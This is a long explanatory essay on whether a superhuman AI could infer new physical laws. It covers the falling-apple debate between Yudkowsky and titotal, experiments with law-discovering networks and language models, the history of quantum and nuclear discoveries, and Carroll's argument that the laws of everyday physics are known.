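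Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, although it might still prefer Newton's theory. He adds that it might guess general relativity from the first frame if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

The claim relies on an ideal form of Bayesian inference, in which a reasoner gives each hypothesis a starting probability and then adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis predicts the data. One version treats every hypothesis as a computer program and gives a program of *L* bits a starting weight of 2^(−*L*), so simple laws begin with an advantage. Suppose a law takes 1,000 bits to write down. Each bit of data that it predicts correctly, and that a rival can only guess, doubles its odds against that rival, so about 1,000 such bits would make up for its low starting weight.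 A single uncompressed webcam image with a million pixels contains 24 million bits, so by this reckoning humans use their evidence very inefficiently.

But bits count only if the hypotheses disagree about them. For two theories A and B and data D, Bayes's rule gives

P(A|D)/P(B|D) = [P(A)/P(B)] × [P(D|A)/P(D|B)].

If both theories predict the images equally well, the last factor is 1, and the odds stay the same no matter how many frames the AI watches.

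The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, centres a long reply to Yudkowsky on underdetermination. The first few images, titotal grants, would teach the AI a lot. From two frames, it could infer that the apple is a solid object in three dimensions, because markings near the centre shift further than those near the edge. A third frame could suggest acceleration. After that, the frames mostly repeat one another, and if twenty of them fit a constant acceleration, the next adds very little. A 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on also contains an enormous number of useless bits.

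Many causes produce a constant acceleration. The ground might push or pull on everything, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, which would look the same according to Einstein's equivalence principle. To prefer Newton's explanation, the AI would have to assume an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple.

A video of two falling apples would even seem to count against Newton, since they fall side by side without moving towards each other. They do attract each other, but far too weakly for a camera to see. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, the force is

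*F* = *Gm*²/*d*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² N.

Each apple accelerates at 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² and moves 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, about a dozen times the width of an atom. titotal's post gives an acceleration and a distance that are more than ten times too small, but its conclusion stands. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 N, some seven billion times the gravitational pull of the other apple. At 30 frames a second, the third frame comes a fifteenth of a second after the first, and in that time the attraction moves each apple by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom.

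Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between ordinary objects in 1798, but he needed an apparatus designed for the purpose. He hung a rod with a small ball at each end from a thin wire, brought lead balls of about 160 kg each close to them, and enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts. He calculated the pull of the lead from how far the wire twisted. Someone watching apples fall cannot separate the attraction between the apples from the effects of the wind, the Earth's gravity and everything else that acts on them.

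The evidence for general relativity is even further beyond what a webcam can record. titotal cites Mercury's orbit and the eclipse, but gives Mercury's discrepancy as 38 arcseconds per century. That was Le Verrier's estimate, and the modern figure is 43. titotal also illustrates the argument with an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics. The programs that drew them contain neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

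### Objections to the reply

Some readers of titotal's post replied that general relativity may be as simple as Newton's theory to a mind at ease with curved geometry. Its equations fit on one line. Both theories predict the same fall, so the video gives no reason to prefer Newton's, and an AI should keep both in mind. This is a good objection to the idea that Newton's theory should be preferred by default. But an AI that ranks theories by simplicity would have had general relativity on its list before it saw the apple, so it would have learned nothing about gravity from the apple. It also could not use general relativity with any confidence, because it would have no way to tell that theory from the others on the list.

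A few images can hold megabytes of data, and one reader guessed that the fundamental laws would fit into a kilobyte of code, but the shortest program that produces the images still might not contain those laws. A program that used them would also have to describe an Earth, an apple, a light source and a camera, which could easily take more code than the laws do. A program with cruder physics, which simply moves a red shape down the screen, could be much shorter.

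Nobody could carry out the ideal calculation either. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, programs of 1,000 bits, while the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real AI would need a way to find the few programs worth testing. It might be far better at this than Einstein was, but we can't use the argument from ideal inference to estimate how much better.

Other readers looked for extra information in the light. A lens bends blue light more than red and leaves coloured fringes in the picture, and the apple's colour depends on the quantum behaviour of its molecules. But a webcam records only three numbers for each pixel, the amounts of light that pass its red, green and blue filters, and many different spectra give the same three numbers. With a spectrograph, which measures the light at each wavelength, an AI might come to suspect quantum mechanics, though it would still have no evidence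 about the curvature of space.

The most interesting objection is that apples could not exist in a purely Newtonian world, because stable atoms require quantum mechanics. An AI that had worked out the consequences of many possible laws might know which ones allow fruit and grass. It would first have to assume that the image was of real matter, and titotal's pictures show that this assumption is unsafe. If the assumption was correct, though, the image would contain evidence that no human would think of using, and nobody knows how much a very strong reasoner could infer from it.

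titotal accepts that no real AI would have so little to go on, and expects one to work out the laws far faster than humans did if it had the same experiments. An AI today can read the results of most published experiments. If those results contain a conflict that everyone has overlooked, it could make a discovery much as Einstein did, without any new instrument.

### Programs that look for laws

Researchers have tested on a small scale whether machines can derive physical laws from data. In 2009, a program at Cornell University recovered Newton's second law from measurements of a swinging pendulum, according to BBC Science Focus. In 2018, an "AI physicist" at MIT analyzed the motion of bouncing balls in simulated worlds, worked out the laws of each world and combined some of those laws into more general theories.

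In the Cornell work, humans had already done much of what titotal calls isolating variables. They chose heavy pendulums, which air resistance hardly affects, and specified the sort of relation the program should look for. A later Columbia Engineering program, described by the Lifeboat Foundation, automates part of this work by searching a video for the smallest set of variables that describes the motion.

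A general-purpose network without such help can predict very well and still not learn the law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million adjustable parameters and learned from 20 billion tokens, each one coordinate of a planet or a sun. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

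They then trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

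The training data explain part of this failure. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was essentially a perfect ellipse. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses in 1609 without any theory of force, and his description would have fitted all these data. Newton also had falling stones and the Moon to explain. Still, a model that had learned even Kepler's laws should not have produced five incompatible formulas.

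Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that fairly simple changes made a large difference. Vafa's group had divided each axis into 7,000 separate bins, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu's group used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's laws need only two, because for a short time step Δ*t*

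*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(Δ*t*)²,

where the acceleration *a* depends on the present position.

When the network was given two past positions, it learned something like Newton's method, and researchers could read the gravitational force from its internal values almost exactly (*R*² of about 0.999). When it was given 100, it learned something like Kepler's method. Researchers could then read the force less accurately (*R*² of about 0.9), but they could read the shape of the ellipse with an *R*² of 0.998.

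The network with the long memory also predicted better, because fitting a curve through many points reduces the effect of noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured Kepler's version. Liu and colleagues got Newton's version by imposing a restriction. They already knew that the restriction was correct and which quantity to look for inside the network, whereas someone searching for an unknown law would know neither.

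In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), Shalyt, Regev and colleagues see a wider trend away from explicit laws. Early AI systems for physics searched for equations, while the most prominent recent ones predict accurately without producing any. The paper sorts discoveries into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, and puts general relativity in the last group. In July 2026, it had AI examples of the first two but only a question mark for the third. Physicists have since used AI on theories of that kind, including in a November 2026 preprint on quantum gravity written with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. The preprint drew mixed reactions, according to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026).

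### Testing models that already know the answer

Unlike the orbit networks, language models can reason about theories in words. But their training data includes physics textbooks, so a model that derives relativity correctly may only be recalling it. One solution is to test models on invented physics. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro everyday descriptions of events in three worlds with different laws. In one, force produces speed instead of acceleration (*F* = *mv*). Another follows Aristotle's mechanics, and the third, Decay World, has unfamiliar rules in four areas of physics.

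Each model had to infer rules from 10 to 12 observations, state them precisely, predict new cases and then look for its own mistakes. Passing required success in the first three stages. The models passed 6 of 15 runs with *F* = *mv*, 6 of 15 with Aristotle and none of 15 in Decay World. There, they nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often the wrong amount, because they reverted to ordinary physics. When a run contained an error, the model failed to find it in its own review at least two-thirds of the time. Newer models have replaced the three tested, but a tendency to revert to known physics would seriously hinder a search for new laws.

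Another solution is to disguise real history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test of an open model with 20 billion parameters on five episodes, two of them invented. For each, the model had to say which of two explanations was a reinterpretation, as Einstein's special relativity was of Hendrik Lorentz's earlier theory. It was right in 87% of trials with the real names and 48% without them, while guessing would give 50%. On relativity, it still scored 100% without names because it could recognise the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2). This was a small model, but the result suggests that a modern model may recognise relativity in almost any disguise.

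Telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't work reliably either, because it still draws on later facts (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). The remaining option is to train a model only on old text.

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could reach general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He would consider an AI that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence. Today's models would probably fail, according to Semafor's account of a conversation with him.

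The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds, because Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable and had predicted that gravity bends light. The AI would still have to work out the mathematics, but it would start with the leap that Zahavy considers the hardest part already made. A cutoff of 1904 would also require it to find special relativity.

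*The Einstein Test* (2026), an opinion article, sets out a stricter procedure. Developers would first submit their system's design and training method. A committee would then choose a historical breakthrough that the developers had not seen in advance, and supply all the knowledge available before it. This would prevent developers from tuning a system to find relativity in particular.

Several groups have already trained small models on old text. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of English text from before 1905. The largest model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931, a cutoff far too late for a test of relativity. Talkie's developers plan a larger model, according to *Introducing talkie*.

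Old text also brings technical problems. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that standard software for reading scanned pages introduced so many errors that models learned only 30% as well as from human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Later facts also slip in through new prefaces and wrong catalogue dates, and talkie had learned about the Second World War and the United Nations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checked for such leaks with questions about 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models' answers were mostly consistent with their cutoffs, but the check could not rule out leaks, and a single leaked paragraph about curved space could spoil a test of whether a model can discover general relativity.

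A model trained on English text would also lack much of what Einstein read, because he worked mainly from papers in German, and the mathematicians Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita published the main guide to the methods he needed in French. If a small historical model derived the theory from clean data, that would be strong evidence that thought was the main thing missing in 1911. A failure would be much weaker evidence against this, because such a model is far less capable than the leading models of 2026.

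## Quantum and nuclear physics, the strongest case for new capabilities

Quantum mechanics and nuclear physics led to the transistor, the laser and the atomic bomb, while general relativity, developed over roughly the same decades, gave engineers almost nothing they could not have managed without it. Nobody in 1890 expected inventions like these, and some eminent scientists of the time thought the main laws of physics were already known.

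### What scientists said before 1900

Lord Kelvin almost certainly did not announce in 1900 that there was nothing new to be discovered in physics, though popular books often quote him as saying so. Passon (2021), in *Kelvin's clouds*, reports that the sentence appears nowhere in Kelvin's writings. In April 1900 Kelvin gave a lecture on two serious problems, or "clouds", in the physics of his day. Passon found thirteen accounts of the lecture in textbooks and popular science, all inaccurate in some way.

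Other statements are genuine but milder when read in full. In a speech in November 1887, printed the next year, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb said that in astronomy "we do appear to be fast reaching the limits of our knowledge". Carter and Carter (2010), in *Newcomb looked to astronomy's future*, point out that he had just refused to say that the age of great discoveries was over. He was also speaking of the old astronomy, which catalogued objects in the sky and calculated their motions, and about that he was nearly right, except for Mercury. Two paragraphs later he recommended the new study of starlight.

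Albert Michelson made a broader claim at the University of Chicago in July 1894. In *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, he called it probable that "most of the grand underlying principles have now been firmly established" and quoted an unnamed physicist's remark that future truths would lie in the sixth decimal place. He had opened by warning that it is never safe to rule out new marvels. But in a 1903 book he wrote that the more important laws "have all been discovered" and that the chance of anyone replacing them was exceedingly remote. By then physicists had found X-rays (1895), radioactivity (1896) and the electron (1897).

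Michelson expected precise measurement to lead to discoveries by exposing exceptions to the known laws, much as Lord Rayleigh had found argon by carefully weighing nitrogen. He was right about the method, but he expected the exceptions to add new laws without overturning the old ones.

It is unclear how many physicists agreed with him. Montambaux (2026) collects the original texts in *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud*. In the 1870s Philipp von Jolly told the young Max Planck that physics was nearly complete. James Clerk Maxwell mentioned a similar opinion in 1871, but only to reject it. Kragh (2012) concludes in *A Sense of Crisis* that some physicists held this view but it was "hardly the generally held view".

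### What physics could not explain in 1900

Kelvin's first cloud was the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Special relativity later explained this failure. His second cloud was a problem with the equipartition theorem of Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann, according to which heat spreads evenly over all the ways a molecule can store energy. Each holds *RT*/2 per mole, where *R* is the gas constant and *T* the temperature. A molecule of two atoms can move in three directions, rotate about two axes and vibrate, which counts twice, for a total of seven. Warming a mole of the gas by one degree should therefore take 7*R*/2 of energy. Chemists measured about 5*R*/2, as if the molecules did not vibrate.

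The colour of hot bodies presented the same problem in a worse form. A blacksmith knows that iron glows red, then orange, then nearly white as it gets hotter. In June 1900 Rayleigh applied equipartition to the light inside a hot cavity. The number of possible vibrations of the light rises with the square of its frequency ν. If each takes an energy *kT*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, the energy per unit of volume and frequency is

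*u* = 8πν²*kT*/*c*³.

The energy given by this formula, added up over all frequencies, is infinite. Under the formula, a brick at room temperature would also shine in orange light about two-thirds as brightly as the surface of the Sun. Rayleigh saw that the formula could hold only at low frequencies.

Planck found the right formula in October 1900, after his colleague Heinrich Rubens told him over a Sunday meal about new measurements at low frequencies. Montambaux puts the meal on 7 October, and Planck presented his law on the 19th:

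*u* = (8πν²/*c*³) × *h*ν/(e^(*h*ν/*kT*) − 1),

where *h* is a new constant of nature. When *h*ν is much smaller than *kT*, this becomes Rayleigh's formula. When it is much larger, the energy almost vanishes. For orange light and a brick at room temperature, *h*ν is about 80 times *kT*, which cuts the glow to about 10⁻³³ of Rayleigh's figure. In December Planck derived the law by assuming that matter exchanges energy with light in lumps of size *h*ν. Einstein used the same idea in 1907 to explain Kelvin's second cloud. At room temperature, collisions between molecules rarely supply a large enough lump to start a vibration.

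Atoms were just as puzzling. Hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, and in 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found that the visible ones fit 364.6 nm × *n*²/(*n*² − 4) for *n* = 3, 4, 5 and 6, but nobody knew why. After Ernest Rutherford showed in 1911 that an atom has a tiny nucleus, physicists also couldn't explain why atoms don't collapse. According to Maxwell's equations, an electron circling a nucleus should radiate away its energy and fall in within about 10⁻¹¹ seconds.

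Physicists also could not explain why copper conducts electricity more than 10²⁰ times better than quartz. Paul Drude proposed in 1900 that electrons move through a metal like a gas, which explained a good deal. But such a gas should also absorb a lot of heat, so metals should need more heat to warm than other solids do, and they don't.

The Sun's energy source was the largest anomaly. A Sun made of carbon and oxygen could burn for only about 1,500 years. Hermann von Helmholtz and Kelvin proposed that the Sun shines because it is slowly shrinking under its own gravity. Kragh (2016) writes in *From Meteoric Hypothesis to Radioactive Speculations* that this remained the standard theory for more than forty years, although it made the Sun only 20 million years old, far younger than geologists thought. James Jeans later calculated in *Astronomy and cosmogony* that shrinkage could supply at most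 about two per cent of the energy the Sun had radiated since the Earth formed.

In 1899 the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin suggested that atoms might be "the seats of enormous energies". He did not mention radioactivity, which Henri Becquerel had discovered three years earlier. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium keeps itself warmer than its surroundings. Each hour, a gram of radium gave off enough heat to bring a gram of water from freezing to boiling, without visibly changing. *The first glimmer of a nuclear Sun* (Skulls in the Stars, 2010) describes how quickly people connected this heat with the Sun's. Chamberlin's guess shows that reasoning from known facts could reveal a large, unknown store of energy, but it gave no hint of how to release it.

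### From quantum mechanics to the transistor and the laser

Niels Bohr derived Balmer's formula in 1913 by allowing the electron only certain orbits, but his rules failed for atoms with more than one electron. Werner Heisenberg in 1925 and Erwin Schrödinger in 1926 replaced them with a general theory, quantum mechanics. Schrödinger's equation describes an electron as a wave, and near a nucleus the wave can take only certain shapes, each with its own energy. The electron cannot drop below the lowest of these energies, so the atom does not collapse. The equation is much harder to solve for many electrons, but physicists could learn a lot from approximate solutions.

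Quantum mechanics explained why metals conduct. In 1928 Felix Bloch showed that an electron wave can travel through a perfectly regular crystal without scattering. In a crystal, the atoms' separate energy levels spread into bands, with gaps between them that no electron can occupy. Each level holds at most two electrons, so the electrons fill the bands from the bottom. In 1931 Alan Wilson used these bands to explain why some crystals conduct and others don't. If the highest occupied band is only partly full, electrons can shift to nearby levels and carry a current, and the material is a metal. If that band is full and the gap above it is wide, they can't, and the material is an insulator. If the gap is narrow, heat lifts a few electrons across it, and the material is a semiconductor.

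Silicon has a gap of 1.1 eV, and at room temperature only about one electron for every five trillion atoms crosses it. Replacing one silicon atom in a million with phosphorus, which has one more outer electron, multiplies the number of free electrons by about five million. Tiny impurities control how well the material conducts. Before people understood this, samples of the same semiconductor behaved so differently that many physicists avoided semiconductors. In 1931 Wolfgang Pauli, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, advised a colleague not to work on them because they were a filthy mess.

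Engineers had been using semiconductors anyway. Ferdinand Braun had noticed in 1874 that some crystals pass current more easily in one direction, and early radio sets relied on this effect. In 1925 Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a solid device that would use an electric field to control a current, but he seems never to have made a working one. The materials were not pure enough until the Second World War, when several laboratories learned to purify silicon and germanium to make good crystal detectors for radar. William Shockley's group at Bell Laboratories then tried a device like Lilienfeld's. It failed, and John Bardeen worked out that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field. While investigating those electrons, he and Walter Brattain made the first transistor in December 1947.

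Theory and experiment alternated here. The group knew from band theory what to look for, and the theory helped Bardeen explain the failure, but no calculation of the time could have predicted how a real germanium surface would behave. For much of the time between 1931 and 1947, the lack of pure crystals limited progress. A better theorist in 1931 could have argued for purifying them sooner, and might have saved most of a decade.

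The laser was late for a different reason. In 1916, nine years before quantum mechanics, Einstein realised that light of the right frequency can make an excited atom emit more light of exactly the same kind. Light passing through a material could therefore grow stronger if more atoms were in the higher energy state than in the lower one. Heat alone can never produce this, because the ratio of atoms in the higher state to atoms in the lower one is then e^(−Δ*E*/*kT*), where Δ*E* is the difference in energy. For the red light of ruby at room temperature, the ratio is about 10⁻³⁰.

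Charles Townes and his students got around the problem for microwaves in 1954 by separating excited ammonia molecules from the rest. Townes and Arthur Schawlow explained in 1958 how to do something similar with light, and Theodore Maiman built the first laser in May 1960. He placed a small rod of synthetic ruby inside a coiled flash lamp made for photography. Other groups had dropped ruby because a published measurement suggested that it wasted nearly all the light it absorbed, but Maiman measured it again and found that it wasted little.

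Manufacturers had made synthetic ruby since the early 1900s, and bright flash lamps existed by the 1930s. A physicist who took Einstein's result seriously could probably have built a laser twenty years earlier. As in Amodei's example of CRISPR, people had the parts but lacked the idea of putting them together. Greater intelligence would have helped more here than with the transistor.

### From the neutron to the chain reaction

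In early 1932 Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris aimed the radiation from beryllium at paraffin wax and saw protons fly out. They thought the radiation was gamma rays. James Chadwick, in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, thought the energies involved made this impossible. He repeated the experiment with other targets, and within weeks he had shown that the radiation consisted of neutral particles about as heavy as protons. Outside physics, the neutron looked like a curiosity. The History of the Twentieth Century's *Chain Reaction* (2022) compares it to a duck-billed platypus.

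In a speech on 11 September 1933, Rutherford reviewed a quarter-century of work on changing one element into another. Nature's summary, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), includes his warning to anyone hoping to get power this way that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". In one version of the speech he was judging only the means then available, while in another he said that physicists were unlikely ever to control atomic energy on a commercially useful scale.

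Rutherford had good reasons to doubt that nuclei could be a practical source of energy. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with fast protons, and each split released about 17 million eV. But nuclei repel protons, and at 250,000 volts only about one proton in a billion had any effect. The experiment therefore used about 15 million times more energy than it released, and no improvement to the machine would have closed that gap. Rutherford mistakenly treated the limits of his own method as limits on every method, even though the same report in Nature called the neutron a powerful weapon of research.

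Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his response to the next day, 12 September. By his own later account, he was waiting at a traffic light when he realized that a nucleus does not repel a neutron, which has no charge, and that if some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction would sustain itself. One neutron would become two, then four, and 2ⁿ after *n* rounds. The year before, he had read an H. G. Wells novel about atomic bombs, which may be why he looked for a way to make the idea work.

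Szilard still needed to know which element would do this, and he could not work it out by thought alone. He favoured beryllium, because an error in the published mass of helium made beryllium's stable nucleus appear unstable. He wanted £2,000 to test all 92 elements one by one, but could not interest other physicists. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

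That same year Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and produced several new radioactive substances, which they took for elements heavier than uranium. The German chemist Ida Noddack objected that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but nobody tested this, partly because every known nuclear reaction had chipped off only small fragments. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that one of the products was barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the nucleus had split in two, and that each split released about 200 million eV.

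Coulomb's law, the rule for electrical forces that dates from 1785, shows roughly where this number comes from. Two charges of *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ units, at a distance of *r* nanometres, have an energy of about

1.44 *Z*₁*Z*₂/*r* eV.

The electrostatic energy of two charges, in electronvolts, has a magnitude of 1.44 times the product of the charges, in units of the proton's charge, divided by the distance between them in nanometres. For an electron 0.1 nm from a proton, this is about 14 eV. Chemical reactions rearrange only the outer electrons and release a few electronvolts per atom. A uranium nucleus has 92 protons. If it splits into equal halves whose centres are 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ nm apart as they separate, their electrostatic energy is 1.44 × 46²/(1.5 × 10⁻⁵), or about 200 million eV. Burning a carbon atom releases about 4 eV, so fission of uranium releases about 2.5 million times as much energy per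 kilogram as burning carbon.

A brilliant chemist of 1890 could have searched every possible compound and found fuels and explosives perhaps a few times better than the best then known. That limit still holds for chemistry. But the chemist had no way of knowing that atoms contain a great deal of charge packed into a space thousands of times smaller than the atom.

After fission was discovered, some physicists still doubted that it could produce a chain reaction. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that Fermi answered a question about chain reactions with "Nuts!" When Isidor Rabi pressed him, he explained that he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if people may die of it. By the spring of 1939, groups in Paris and New York had found by measurement that fissioning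 uranium releases extra neutrons. Fermi led the team that produced the first chain reaction, in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and destroyed two Japanese cities the next month.

Until 1934, the pace of experiments limited progress. Nobody could have deduced from the data of 1900 that neutrons exist or that uranium emits several when it splits. Between 1934 and 1938, the delay was mostly due to poor reasoning, since Fermi had produced fission without recognizing it and Noddack had suggested the right explanation. A reasoner who took her suggestion seriously could have asked for the decisive test within weeks. From 1942, industrial capacity was the limit. The American project cost about two billion dollars and employed some 130,000 people at its peak, and it moved as fast as it did because of the war.

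### The argument from past error

People who expect new powers from superhuman AI can make a strong argument from this history. Unlike the 10th-century reader with the blueprint, the physicists of 1894 had exact laws that had passed many tests, and whole industries, such as the telegraph and electric power, depended on them. A leading experimenter judged that most of the main principles were known. Fifty-one years later, people could release millions of times more energy from a kilogram of matter than those principles seemed to allow. Today's confidence also rests on exact laws and many tests, so it would be rash to assume that the next fifty years of discovery, which an AI might compress into far fewer, will bring nothing comparable.

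The argument also holds for experts who weren't complacent. Kelvin knew where the theory was failing, and he still didn't foresee what would follow. *Atomic Transmutation* reports that he had read Rutherford's book on radioactivity, yet in 1907 he remained unconvinced that elements change into one another. Rutherford knew more about the nucleus than anyone alive, and he dismissed atomic power nine years before the first chain reaction. If experts who had the evidence could miss so much, the failure of today's physicists to imagine a new capability is weak evidence that none exists.

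One weakness is the small number of cases. Jolly and Michelson made their judgements twenty years apart, but they were judging much the same physics and the same revolution proved them both wrong, so they count as one failure. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way of estimating chances from a short record, gives a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next judgement will fail after *k* failures in *n* trials, so one failure in one trial raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3. People are also more likely to remember confident statements that turned out to be wrong than ones that turned out to be right, such as the claim by 19th-century chemists that no reagent would turn lead into gold.

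The rule also assumes that the trials are alike, but 1900 was unusual because unexplained phenomena were everywhere. A physicist at a desk could not explain the colour of the lamp, the copper in its wires or the sunlight in the window. The equipment needed to study these puzzles was also small and inexpensive. Chadwick's apparatus could be held in one hand, and the equipment with which Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission fits on a single table. Kragh estimates that the world had between 1,200 and 1,500 academic physicists around 1900. So few people could make so much progress because the theory was failing for ordinary matter, which they could test on a bench. For the same reason, a better theory quickly gave them new things to do with ordinary matter.

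Anyone applying the argument to the present would have to point to something similar, or explain why a new theory would be useful without it. Defenders of present physics add that today's theory, unlike that of 1894, has a stated range of validity.

There may still be anomalies that nobody has noticed. Abel Niépce de Saint-Victor reported in 1857 that uranium salts fog a photographic plate, but nobody followed it up, and Becquerel rediscovered the effect 39 years later. The list of known anomalies in 1894 therefore left out the one that led to nuclear energy, although anyone with a plate and some uranium could have found it. An AI that read every old report and ran many cheap experiments would be well placed to find another, if there is one.

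Shalyt and colleagues suggest how an AI's failure to find a new theory might be informative. Suppose AI systems can discover simple laws in artificial worlds and rediscover historical theories absent from their training data, but produce nothing comparable about the real world. The cause might then lie in physics itself as well as in the AI's design, because the remaining theories are too complicated or nobody can test them.

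## The Standard Model and the claim that everyday physics is complete

Physicists in 1894 had exact, well-tested laws but could not tell where those laws would fail. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that physicists today can tell, and that the laws fail only under conditions people don't meet in everyday life. He made the claim for a general audience in *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010) and gave the full argument in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). If he is right, a superhuman AI will find no new law that matters for the everyday world.

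The argument concerns the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. The Standard Model describes electrons, neutrinos, the quarks inside protons and neutrons, and several heavier particles, along with the electromagnetic force, the two nuclear forces and the Higgs field. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel-winning particle physicist, argues for the name "Core Theory" in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015). He thinks the theory completes the analysis of matter for practical purposes, because experimenters have tested its equations far more accurately, and under more extreme conditions, than chemistry, biology or engineering requires.

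### Effective field theory

Newton's law of gravitation fails where gravity is strong, but we could learn this only from measurement, not from the formula *GMm*/*r*². As Carroll points out, the law could just as well have failed where gravity is very weak, at high speeds or for antimatter.

The Core Theory is a quantum field theory, in which particles are ripples in fields that fill all of space. Physicists now treat it as an effective field theory, meaning one that is accurate below a stated energy and does not depend on the details of what happens above it. They choose an energy Λ, the cutoff, and leave out everything beyond it. What they leave out can affect low-energy experiments in two ways. It shifts constants such as the electron's mass and charge, which physicists measure anyway, and it adds an endless series of correction terms. For a simple field φ, the potential energy is

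½*m*²φ² + *c*₃Λφ³ + *c*₄φ⁴ + (*c*₅/Λ)φ⁵ + (*c*₆/Λ²)φ⁶ + …,

where *m* is the mass of the field's particle and the *c*'s are plain numbers. The field has units of energy and every term must come out as energy to the fourth power, which fixes the powers of Λ. In a process at energy *E*, the φ⁶ term therefore matters less than the φ⁴ term by a factor of about (*E*/Λ)². Far below the cutoff, the later terms hardly count. As *E* approaches Λ, they all become important and the theory stops being useful.

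Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of radioactive beta decay is an example of this. It contains a constant that corresponds to an energy of about 3 × 10¹¹ eV. The theory agreed well with low-energy measurements, but at a few times that energy it gives probabilities greater than one. Physicists could therefore tell, without experiments at such high energies, that something new had to appear at or below that point. It was the W boson, which carries the weak nuclear force and has a mass of 8 × 10¹⁰ eV. Experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found it in 1983.

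### The six steps

Carroll's argument runs as follows:

1. We have good reasons to think that the laws underlying everyday life take the form of an effective quantum field theory.
2. The Core Theory is such a theory, and it agrees with all experiments in the everyday regime.
3. Within this framework, it could be wrong in only two ways: the known fields could behave differently, or there could be additional fields.
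4. A change in the known fields large enough to matter would grossly violate what effective field theory leads us to expect, and experiments limit such changes.
5. Experiments also show that the particles of any additional field are too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter.
6. We therefore have good reason to believe that we completely know the laws underlying everyday life.

He bases the first step on the physicist Steven Weinberg's argument that almost any theory that obeys quantum mechanics, relativity and a form of locality will look like a quantum field theory at low energies. Locality here means that distant experiments do not affect each other. Even if the deepest theory involves strings or a grainy space, the Core Theory would still hold at low energies. Weinberg called his argument a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously.

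The energies in the second step leave a wide margin. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN smashes protons together at about 10¹³ eV, but many quarks and other particles inside the protons share that energy. Carroll therefore takes 10¹¹ eV per particle as the level that experimenters have thoroughly explored. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 eV, and a proton in a speeding bullet has only about 0.01 eV from the bullet's motion. Fusing deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, releases 1.8 × 10⁷ eV. To be safe, Carroll draws the boundary of everyday life at 10⁹ eV, a hundredth of the tested level.

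The fourth step assumes that the numbers *c* are neither huge nor tiny, which is an expectation rather than a law and has already failed at least once. In *Theory Vision, LHCP 2016*, Wilczek discusses a number in the theory of the strong force that could have been about 1 but is less than a billionth. But this number is surprisingly small, and Carroll's argument would fail only if some number were surprisingly large. In a chemical reaction at 10 eV, with Λ at 10¹¹ eV, (*E*/Λ)² is 10⁻²⁰, so *c* would have to be about 10¹⁸ to change the reaction by one per cent.

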